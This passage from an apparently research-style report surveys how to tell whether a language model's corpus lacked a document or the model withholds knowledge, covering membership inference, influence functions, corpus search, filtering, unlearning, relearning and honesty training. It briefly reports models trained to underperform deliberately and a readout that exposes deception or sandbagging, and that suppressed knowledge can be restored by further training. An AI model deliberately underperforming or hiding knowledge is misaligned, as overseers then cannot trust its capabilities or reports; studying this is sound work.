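Suppose a test catches 20 percent of members at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, which is far better than the main test in this experiment. If a document had an even chance of being absent, then by Bayes' rule the chance after a negative result is

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.80) = 55 percent

The test would give a negative result for 99 percent of absent documents, but also for 80 percent of present ones. At the measured detection rate of 3.8 percent, a negative result raises the chance that the document was absent only from 50 to 51 percent. A positive result is more useful, because it would raise the chance that the document was present from 50 to 95 percent with the first test and to 79 percent at the measured rate.

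A negative result is stronger evidence of absence when the document, if present, would have appeared several times. Banaei and colleagues also inserted some scientific papers more than once. The values in the last column are based on even odds between no copies and the number in the first column.

| Copies inserted | Members caught at 1% false alarms | Chance of absence after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
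| 1 | 6% | 51% |
| 2 | 14% | 54% |
| 4 | 41% | 63% |
| 8 | 79% | 83% |

The detection rates for repeated papers are rough because each is based on about 100 pairs. Still, a good test could give reasonable evidence that a corpus did not contain many copies of a document. It couldn't rule out a single copy, but a single copy may have had little effect on the model anyway. The test also couldn't show that the facts in the document were missing from the corpus, since they may appear on hundreds of other pages in different wording.

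Testing many documents together also helps. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership tests work on large language models only when they combine evidence from many documents. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect a collection 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. If an archive of novels had a 50 percent chance of being absent, a negative result from such a test would raise that chance to 83 percent.

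But this needs a very good reference model and non-members of the same kind as the documents being tested. With the published model from before midtraining as the reference, Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs instead of 13. When they compared 13 scientific papers with Stack Exchange posts, none of which the model had seen, the test wrongly identified the papers as members more than 99.9 percent of the time. Pooled membership tests are also poor at estimating the make-up of a whole corpus, and LLMSurgeon did much better at this.

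An outsider usually can't measure these error rates for a closed model, because that requires similar models trained with and without the document. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) describes exceptions, including random strings planted in advance. For example, a Breton library could pick one of 1,000 random strings and publish it with its catalogue. A later model that was not trained on that string would have a one in 1,000 chance of giving it a higher probability than all the other 999. An ordinary ranking would not show that the catalogue was missing, since the model could have been trained on it without retaining the string.

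### What data attribution estimates

Banaei and colleagues had to train a second model to measure the effect of their documents. With data attribution, researchers try to estimate, without retraining, how much less probable a given answer would have been if the developer had left out a particular document.

The best-known method is the influence function, which comes from statistics. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The influence of a document *z* on an answer *q* is

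*I*(*z*, *q*) = *g*(*q*)ᵀ × *H*⁻¹ × *g*(*z*)

- *g*(*z*) is a list with one number per weight. It gives the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the document more probable, which is roughly how training on it pushes them.
- *H* is a table that describes how sharply the average penalty on the whole corpus rises when the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, *H*⁻¹, shrinks movements that would damage predictions elsewhere and enlarges those that the rest of the corpus hardly opposes.
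- *g*(*q*) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the answer more probable. The ᵀ means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

Suppose a model has two weights, *g*(*z*) is (2, 2) and *g*(*q*) is (1, 1). Suppose also that *H* has 10 for the first weight, 0.5 for the second and no interaction between them. The influence is then 2 ÷ 10 + 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4.2, and 4 of that comes through the second weight, which the other documents barely constrain.

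A positive influence means that the document made the answer more probable. Dividing the influence by the number of training documents estimates how much the answer's log-probability would fall if the document were removed.

The calculation takes a great deal of compute. For a model with a billion weights, *H* would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need *g*(*z*) for every document they want to rank, and calculating it for the entire corpus takes about as much compute as training on the corpus once.

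The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the penalty, a condition large models don't fully meet, and that removing a document changes the weights only slightly. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the formula's results for neural networks often match actual retraining poorly and are closer to the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model.

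### What attribution found in large models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. To save computation, they approximated *H* layer by layer and often scored only training passages that shared distinctive words with the question. The most influential passages tended to overlap with the question in wording in the smaller models, but were more often related in theme in the larger ones. English passages also had more influence in the larger models than in the smaller ones when the question was translated into Korean or Turkish. Influence fell to almost nothing when a passage gave the two halves of a fact in the opposite order from the question.

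An influential passage need not contain the answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compressed the lists *g*(*z*) enough to search all 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-weight model's corpus. They compared their method, TrackStar, with BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that raised the probability of the answer when the model trained on them again. Some of those passages only supported a good guess, for instance by linking a kind of name to a country.

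In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked five million documents by their influence on how two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, handled factual questions and simple mathematical ones. The answers to factual questions often appeared in the 500 most influential documents, but the answers to mathematical questions appeared there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The documents that influenced the mathematical answers tended to demonstrate a method, such as in a formula or code, and the same documents helped with many questions of the same type. If a model fails at a type of problem, its corpus may therefore lack worked examples of the method, and searching the corpus for a particular answer would not reveal this.

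Researchers still disagree about how far to trust such rankings. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on choosing training data, finding harmful examples and tracing facts. No method was best at all three tasks, and simpler techniques were sometimes competitive.

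The OLMo 2 experiment shows a problem that better approximations won't fix. The measured effect of training on a document once was small compared with the variation between documents, and training on one set of papers also raised the probability the model assigned to other papers. When an answer depends slightly on each of thousands of similar pages, the top-ranked page may matter hardly more than the ones below it.

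### Why a ranking can't name what is missing

Computing *g*(*z*) requires the document's text, so attribution can't rank a document that nobody has collected. It can still identify the documents that influenced the model's answer in its absence. If the teacher's model wrongly dated her novel to 1931, and Olmo's developers found the same error in their own model, they could rank the documents in their corpus by their influence on the answer "1931". The top documents might concern another novel by the same author, or a French translation published that year.

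That would explain the error but wouldn't prove that the correct year was missing from the corpus. Chang and colleagues' results show that influential passages often don't state the relevant fact, even when other passages in the corpus do. Anyone who can compute the ranking has the corpus and could search it for a page with the right year.

### Searching the corpus itself

Infini-gram, an index that Ai2 uses for its open corpora, sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, as a dictionary sorts words. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches. For 4.6 trillion tokens, this takes about 42 halvings.

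*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this index to compare a model's answer with its full training data. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the corpus, keeps those made of the rarest words, and shows the documents that contain them, usually within seconds. A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, so OLMoTrace doesn't estimate influence. To check whether the novel is absent, the investigator would search directly for its title and author.

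If an exact search of the complete training data finds no copy of a phrase, the data did not contain that exact wording, but it may still have contained the document's content. Shi and colleagues counted a text as a non-member if fewer than 20 percent of its 13-token sequences appeared in OLMo 2's training data. In the texts they kept, an average of 5 percent of the sequences still appeared there. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of data for passages of at least 40 words shared with documents they had expected to be new, and removed 156 of those documents. They note that shorter overlaps and heavy paraphrases may remain.

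An exact search can easily fail in Breton. The language changed its spelling in 1941, when "Breiz", the name of Brittany, became "Breizh". A search for a 1920s title in its modern spelling would miss the original, and a search for either spelling would miss a French review that translated the title. The teacher would have to try each version, along with the names of the author and characters.

Membership tests can also miss reworded copies of training documents. Duan and colleagues replaced about 5 percent of the words in known members with words of similar meaning. The tests flagged less than 1 percent of these altered members at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of true non-members. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a reworded text can preserve sensitive information without matching the original string.

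A model can carry over some of what it learned from one version of a text to another. When Banaei and colleagues trained on the source files of scientific papers and tested the text of the corresponding PDFs, the effect was about a third as large as on the source files, with an uncertainty range of a tenth to a half. So a model may benefit from a document that neither an exact search nor a membership test can detect.

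Searching by meaning would find more of these cases but could still miss some. An investigator could estimate what share it misses by running the same search for similar novels known to be in the corpus, including some that appear only in translation or in reviews. If the search found 90 percent of those, finding nothing for the teacher's novel would be much stronger evidence of absence than any membership test could give.

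### Predicting which new text would help

The influence formula doesn't require *z* to have been in the corpus, so a developer can score a document it hasn't used. A positive score predicts that adding the document would make the right answer more probable. To improve answers about Breton literature, for example, the developer could write questions with known answers, then score samples from a library catalogue, a newspaper archive and a collection of translated encyclopedia articles.

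Related methods have improved the choice of training data. *DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Madry, 2024) estimated how candidate documents would affect performance on a set of target tasks, then trained models on those with the best predicted effect. These models performed as well as models trained with twice the computation on data chosen by other methods. Choosing text that resembled sources people consider high quality sometimes did no better than choosing at random. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) selected examples for instruction tuning by comparing their gradients, the same kind of list as *g*(*z*), with those of a few examples of the target task. Training on the best 5 percent often worked better than training on everything.

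These scores treat each document separately, so ten copies of the same catalogue entry would all score highly, although the tenth would add much less than the first. A developer would therefore need a small training run to check that the selected text helps. The scores also depend on the questions. If nobody writes a question about Breton novels, a catalogue that would fill the gap may score no higher than any other text.

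## Can missing knowledge be told apart from withheld knowledge?

Someone who has a model's weights can sometimes tell missing knowledge from withheld knowledge, but text output alone is rarely enough. If later training only taught the model to withhold an answer, its internal activity usually still contains that answer. If later training suppressed the knowledge more deeply, a little further training often brings it back. No test reliably distinguishes a model that never learned something from one that learned it and then thoroughly lost it.

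Developers can cause all three situations on purpose. They can filter a subject out of the corpus, train a finished model to remove its knowledge of that subject (called unlearning), or train it to refuse. Some combine these methods. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal information from the pretraining data and then adding separate safety training. If Beam doesn't give someone's address, either step could be the reason.

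### Removing one subject on purpose

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, created such a gap to study its effects. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, leaving out biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which was 8.4 percent of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. A weaker version restored the flagged documents from the final stage that a classifier labeled harmless.

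The test questions covered harmless knowledge used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. In one version, the model chose from four options. In the other, the prompt contained only the question, and the researchers checked which of the four answers the model gave the highest probability. Guessing would score 25 percent on both.

| Model | Removed subject, options shown | Removed subject, options hidden | General ability (average of four tests) |
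|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The researchers also applied circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles a model's internal activity on a chosen subject, to the unfiltered model. On these questions, it suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did, so no one could tell from the scores alone which method a developer had used.

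Further training did show a difference. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the removed subject, or about 305 million tokens, which was over ten times the resistance of earlier methods applied after pretraining. Fully restoring the knowledge would presumably take more. Training on unrelated text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking. Since that text didn't teach the subject, the knowledge must still have been in the circuit-broken model.

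The two kinds of model also differed when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, so they could use facts they otherwise lacked. The models with circuit breaking still did badly.

These researchers had a matched unfiltered model for comparison, which outsiders almost never do. They note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful text, but that none has given precise details of what it removed or how much. An outsider has to rely on less direct signs:

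| Sign | Access needed | What it can help to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and wrong answers | Text output | Very little on their own |
| Use of information in the prompt | Text output | Missing facts from suppressed ones |
| Multiple-choice scores | Text output | Some knowledge from none, if the questions have no shortcuts |
| Surprise at true statements | Token probabilities | Well-covered subjects from thinly covered ones |
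| Traces in internal activity | Weights | Withheld answers from missing ones |
| Speed of relearning | Weights | Buried knowledge from missing knowledge |

### Recognising the right answer

Multiple-choice tests tend to overestimate a model's leftover knowledge, though they may reveal answers that it can recognise but not produce. On the original version of O'Brien and colleagues' test, always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent, and three other models scored between 50 and 55 percent without seeing the questions.

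The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly in this way. Even on the remaining 868, which gave the "options shown" scores above, the strongly filtered model beat guessing by 10 points, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. With the options hidden, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing. Some of those 10 points probably came from skill at multiple choice rather than knowledge of biology. In another experiment, the researchers trained filtered models on documents full of deliberate errors about the subject, and the models' scores often went up. They suspect that the documents taught the models enough vocabulary to exploit shortcuts.

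*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) reports the same problem in a model trained on Chinese books selected as pre-1840 works. The model had to match historical people with their courtesy names, the formal names that educated Chinese people took as adults. For people born in 1840 or later, it was right 35 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A smaller model whose books excluded the whole Qing dynasty, which began in 1644, scored 33 percent. Courtesy names are related in meaning to given names, so a model can do better than chance without having read about the person.

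A score near chance is more informative if the model can handle the test format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the unfiltered model and one filtered model on almost 99,000 other multiple-choice questions. Both gained about 2 points, so unfamiliarity with the format didn't explain the gap between them. But a score near chance doesn't show why the knowledge is unavailable, since unlearning can produce the same score. A score far below chance would suggest that the model identifies the right answers and avoids them, unless the wrong options are especially tempting, like the famous names in Abdallah and colleagues' tests.

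### Models that have read only old text

Models trained only on old text offer a cleaner example of missing knowledge, because their developers had no need to hide later events from them. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a modern model to ignore events after some date doesn't reliably work. One of the largest models trained on old text is talkie, which has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes similar models for Polish, trained on text from before 1918.

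Researchers test such models by measuring their surprise, the pretraining penalty divided by text length, on descriptions of dated events. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The surprise of their model, TypewriterLM, began to rise around its cutoff of 1913 and stayed higher afterwards, while that of a modern Llama model was roughly flat.

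In a controlled comparison, Liu trained two models with 294 million weights on the same old Chinese books, but added later court records to one model's training data. On histories of each decade up to the 1810s, the models' surprise scores differed by at most 2 percent. From the 1820s, where the added records begin, the model without them scored 7 to 20 percent higher. So surprise reflects which sources about a period were in a model's training data. It doesn't give a single cutoff year. For example, the model named after 1840 had a boundary nearer 1820.

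Small leaks of later text into the corpus are much harder to detect. TypewriterLM produced some facts about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to volumes of long-running series that a library had catalogued under the year the series began. They also tested talkie after its post-training. Under their strict standard, it correctly recalled 34.5 percent of events from before its cutoff and 0.0 percent of later ones. Yet Levine and colleagues report that talkie knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. A model can therefore score zero on a thousand questions and still have knowledge from text that got into the corpus by accident.

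The same test shows that a low score can mislead. Before post-training, talkie recalled only 2.9 percent of the earlier events. It had already been trained on the old books, so most of the later improvement probably came from learning to answer questions. An investigator who tested only the base model would have greatly overestimated the gaps in its corpus.

### Refusals and wrong guesses

Some evidence supports treating a wrong guess as a sign of missing knowledge, but a refusal is not necessarily a sign of withheld knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They removed whole documents for some models and only the medical words and phrases for others. When only the words and phrases were removed, the largest model predicted medical text only as well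 as a model trained on unfiltered data with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute.

When given users' health questions, this model didn't usually say that it lacked the information. Some answers were irrelevant or just repeated one word. Others were fluent but false, such as a warning that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer.

A refusal doesn't show that the model is withholding knowledge. After the same refusal training, the model with the finer filter declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, although it had far less medical knowledge to withhold. Wrong answers are ambiguous too, because developers can train a model to underperform deliberately.

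Supplying the answer in the prompt is a better test, and it requires only the model's text output. If a model can't use a passage about one subject but handles equally difficult passages about related subjects, unlearning or refusal training is a more likely explanation than ignorance. If the model can use the passage, that is weaker evidence of ignorance, because an unlearning method might remove facts without affecting the model's ability to read about them.

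Someone with access to token probabilities can look for similar damage. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports that filtering out medical documents raised the penalty on correct answers to medical questions by 1.27 in a model with a billion weights, compared with an unfiltered model. Applying the unlearning method RMU to the filtered model raised it by 4.69. A model that gives the right answer a much lower probability than an ignorant model would has probably been trained against it. But for comparison, an investigator needs a similar model that is merely ignorant.

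### Traces inside the model

An investigator who has the model's weights can look for the answer in its internal activity. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a readout that found the right answer when a prompt told the model to deceive, when training had taught it to underperform, and after circuit breaking. After unlearning with RMU, which pushes a model's activity on a subject towards random values, the readout found no more than it did for items the model had never known. Yet a little more training after RMU can restore some of the knowledge. Clear signs of the answer in the model's activity are therefore good evidence that the model is withholding it, but their absence doesn't show that the answer was missing from the corpus.

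The trace also has to concern the particular answer. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether a word was medical. These worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one, and the difference shrank as the models grew. The filtered models may just have been separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones. They did worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease, which takes more medical knowledge.

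Other internal measures describe the model as a whole. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports one that predicts how easily unlearned models recover. Models it scored as having more accessible knowledge needed fewer training steps to recover (rank correlation −0.70), but it did not predict which facts would return.

### How quickly the knowledge comes back

If unlearning only hides knowledge, a model should relearn the subject faster than one that was never trained on it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) with 254-million-parameter models trained on English Wikipedia. They removed biology in several ways, then counted how many tokens of biology text each model needed before it predicted that text as well as an ordinary model.

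| How they removed biology | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related sciences | 92 million |
| Confining biology to certain weights, then deleting them | 92 million |

In these results, fast relearning was a sign of hidden knowledge. But slow relearning did not show that the corpus lacked biology, because the model in the last row had trained on the biology articles and still relearned as slowly as the model trained on the most heavily filtered data.

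Glarou and Jaggi found a more extreme case. They filtered out medical documents, then at regular intervals during pretraining used some of them to push the model away from medical text. With a billion weights, this model needed about 2.1 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered one, 20 times as many as a model with filtering alone needed. Very slow relearning may therefore be a sign of deliberate suppression.

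There is also no standard recovery speed to compare a model with. Filtering alone set Shilov and colleagues' model back by 85 million tokens, but Glarou and Jaggi's by only about 100,000. That is less text than many novels contain and can't have taught the model much medicine, so much of the recovery probably came from getting used to the style of medical papers. The advantage of unlearned models also varies. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, the finer filter took 13 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, but filtering whole documents took only 1.5 times as many. With image models, *UNO* (2025) found that unlearned models recovered more than a retrained control on one dataset and less on another.

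The shape of the recovery curve may be more informative than the total. Rathi and Radford's unlearned models improved steeply almost at once, while their filtered models improved gradually. Recovery is the strongest evidence of withheld knowledge when the new training text doesn't contain the answers. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), training on such text restored knowledge in unlearned models but didn't improve models that had never learned it.

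An investigator can also do without a second model by comparing facts within one model. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a model relearned pairs of items faster than it learned matched new pairs in all three runs of the main experiment. The teacher in Brittany could ask a colleague with an open-weight model to train one copy on the novel's real year of publication and other copies on equally plausible wrong years. If the model learned the real year clearly faster, and the same happened with other novels known to be in its corpus but not with invented ones, the real year was probably in its corpus. If it learned all the years at the same speed, the real year might have been missing from the corpus, or the model might have been trained on it without retaining anything.

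## Does honesty training hold on subjects the corpus barely covered?

Honesty training holds only partly on subjects the corpus barely covered. Models trained to say "I don't know" can do so on subjects that their training examples never mentioned, but they still often make up answers about obscure or nonexistent things. Some evidence suggests they do worse on real but obscure things than on invented ones, perhaps because a slightly familiar name is enough to prompt an answer. The studies so far leave out much of the range between obscure and famous, so they can't show whether errors peak there.

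### How a model learns to abstain

Base models seldom decline to answer, but developers can teach them to abstain by fine-tuning them on questions and answers:

1. Ask the pretrained model each training question many times.
2. If it is sometimes right, keep the correct answer as the target.
3. If it is never right, make "I don't know" the target.
4. Fine-tune the model on these targets.

The "I don't know" labels have to go on questions that the model being trained can't answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed this with trivia questions and Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. When they labeled unfamiliar questions, the model declined more often as test questions became less familiar, but when they labeled the same number of random questions, it declined familiar and unfamiliar ones about equally often.

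Reinforcement learning can teach the same habit. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also scored −3, the model guessed at unfamiliar questions. When it scored 0, the model increasingly declined them. Under the second scheme, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is better than declining only when *p* is above 60 percent.

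Developers often score long answers with a second model, called a reward model. It may be no more accurate about Breton novels than the model it is scoring. Kang and colleagues found that a reward model's scores for unfamiliar claims tend towards the scores that unfamiliar examples had in its training data. They made models' biographies and plot summaries more factual by training reward models not to overrate such claims. Badhe and colleagues add that the data used to train reward models is heavily skewed towards common subjects.

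### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that confabulation survives post-training because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model is 20 percent sure of a date, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and declining earns none. Declining never scores better, however unsure the model is. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give some.

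They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for guessing is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The expected score from guessing is above zero only when *p*, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the confidence threshold *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points at 75 percent and 9 points at 90 percent. With a penalty of 1, a model with a 20 percent chance of being right loses an average of 0.6 points by guessing.

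Ordinary grading rewards guessing only slightly on thinly covered subjects, but most of the guesses it encourages there are false. The argument shows that this incentive exists, but not how strongly developers respond to it. Some developers clearly train against it. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and things, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of the questions.

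### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to confabulate. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first measured what a base version of Google's PaLM 2 could already answer. They tested it on questions based on Wikidata, such as who founded an organisation, using ten prompts with different worked examples for each question. From each prompt they collected the model's top answer and 16 random samples. They labelled 36 percent of the questions unknown because the model never answered them correctly.

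They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of questions with correct answers, each set from a single category. None of these copies learned to decline to answer, so lower accuracy on the test means more false answers. The table compares each copy at its best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, with the same copy after 50 passes.

| Training questions that the base model answered correctly | Test accuracy at best point | Test accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy after 50 passes on facts the base model always got right |
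|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes, as its top answer | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Never | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got 44 percent of the questions wrong that it had always answered correctly before. The harm came from learning the unknown facts, which happened slowly. At the best point, the model had learned few of them, and removing them from mixed training sets made almost no difference. A simple formula fitted the results of all the mixed sets well:

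accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* and *u* are the known and unknown examples that the model had learned, each as a share of the whole training set. On seven kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data, the effect of unknown examples was smaller (−3.0) but still negative. So a model that learns the locations of unfamiliar places can become more likely to be wrong about who founded a company.

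Kang and colleagues propose that a model that can't connect an unfamiliar question to its answer can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. In one experiment, they trained Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions, where the right answer to unfamiliar ones was always B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached an even split between B and C. A model trained on confident, specific answers to unfamiliar questions learns to answer the same way when it doesn't know.

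This also explains why relabelling helps. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half unknown facts and changed the answers to those facts to "I don't know". Out of 1,000 test questions, the model trained on the original set got 430 right and 570 wrong. The model trained on the relabelled set got about 363 right and 224 wrong, and answered "I don't know" to 413. Under ordinary grading, the first model scores higher, 430 to 363. If each wrong answer loses a point, the first scores −140 and the second about 139.

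Later work has mostly supported the link between new facts and confabulation. Gekhman and colleagues report that a separate study using multiple-choice questions agreed with theirs, and that Meta matched Llama 3's instruction-tuning examples to what the model already knew. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that learning a new fact also makes the words of its answer more probable in unrelated contexts.

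These experiments concern facts that a model can't produce, some of which may have been in its corpus. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) found that trying more paraphrases produced the right answer for 18 to 24 percent of the errors that had looked like missing knowledge. About ten paraphrases were enough to sort most errors reliably.

### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

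Models have internal signals that track whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for these signals in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features. Many of these features respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an item known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got everything wrong. They discarded the rest.

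Some features were active almost only for known things and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four types. One "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men". Strengthening that feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown things. Removing the feature's influence from the weights made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

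The autoencoders were built for the base model, but the features they found controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that the signal develops in pretraining and that post-training connects it to the words "I don't know". If so, honesty training depends on a signal that the corpus shaped.

In 2025, Anthropic's online research series Transformer Circuits Thread described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Certain "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks the assistant something, and features for known names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declined to answer. When the researchers activated the "known" features, it named a sport, apparently at random.

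The same mechanism may explain some natural errors. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he didn't write. The "known" features were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer, as it already did for Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. So the model may have answered because the name was familiar, even though it couldn't recall a paper. This is one case, and the researchers warn that the features they found capture only part of the mechanism. For example, activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan.

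*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a different balance in ten open models, where parts in the earlier layers pushed towards answering and parts in later layers pushed back, often too weakly. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27 percent of unanswerable questions, even though their internal activity contained information that distinguished these from answerable ones. Many of the questions had no definite answer or came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, so the results may not apply to obscure facts.

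### Do errors peak on half-familiar subjects?

If a familiar name switches off refusals, confident errors should be most common on subjects that a model recognises but knows little about. Their rate is the share of questions the model answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are wrong. Some invented numbers show how this could produce a peak:

| Subject | Questions answered | Answers that are wrong | Confident errors |
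|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly unknown | 10% | 98% | 10% |
| Half-familiar | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| Well known | 98% | 5% | 5% |

If the model never declined to answer, the rates would be 98, 60 and 5 percent, with no peak in the middle. We should therefore expect a peak in the middle only in models that are good at declining to answer on unknown subjects.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) fits this, though it counted only right and wrong answers, not abstentions. Llama 3 8B got 95 percent of answers wrong for the least popular subjects and 48 percent wrong for the most popular. But errors that draw on something the model associates with the subject, like the Karpathy answer, rose from 1 percent for the least popular subjects to 14 percent for the most popular.

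Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct support for the prediction in *HalluHard*. They asked models about artworks and research papers, using the same question templates for invented items and for real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models did worse on the real items and were more likely to decline questions about the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items leave some traces in the corpus, while invented ones leave no consistent trace. They didn't check this against a corpus, and they asked only 50 questions of each kind.

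In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names into more than 60,000 plausible terms, events and works, such as "levamisole dermatitis", and kept only those with no exact match in Dolma, a public corpus. They tested eight models, including an OLMo model trained on Dolma. The rates at which the models declined questions about these invented items correlated well with their rates for rare real items (0.78) and much less with their rates for common ones (0.31).

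Jung and Gonen conclude that invented things can stand in for rare ones. This seems to conflict with Fan and colleagues' results, but a correlation doesn't show that models decline equally often for both. Models could always decline 20 percentage points less often for rare things than for invented ones and still show a perfect correlation. Jung and Gonen's rare things also had at most 15 matches in Dolma, and their common ones at least 500, so the comparison misses familiarity without much knowledge if that is most likely in between.

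Other evidence is harder to interpret. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how often a medical concept appears in hospital records and how often models invent a code for it. The correlation could also be near zero if models invent codes most often for moderately common concepts, and a concept's frequency in hospital records is a poor guide to its frequency in a web corpus.

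Fame alone doesn't seem to cause errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models on pairs of scientists and found that errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. In one GPT setting, the error rate was 8.2 percent in these cases and 13.5 percent in the others. The errors seemed to come from specific associations, such as a scientist's link to an institution or award. However, the models were choosing between two names, so the test didn't measure whether they would decline to answer.

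A better test would use Olmo, whose training corpus is public. Researchers could ask it about things the corpus mentions 0, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times, and count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. If the prediction is correct, wrong answers would be most common somewhere in the middle of that range.

### Results by subject

Fan and colleagues also tested longer conversations in four fields, with three questions each. They told models to cite sources, and a grader with web search checked whether each source existed and supported the claim. The table shows the share of claims that failed this check. For code, it instead shows the share of responses with an invented package, function or similar error.

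| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% |
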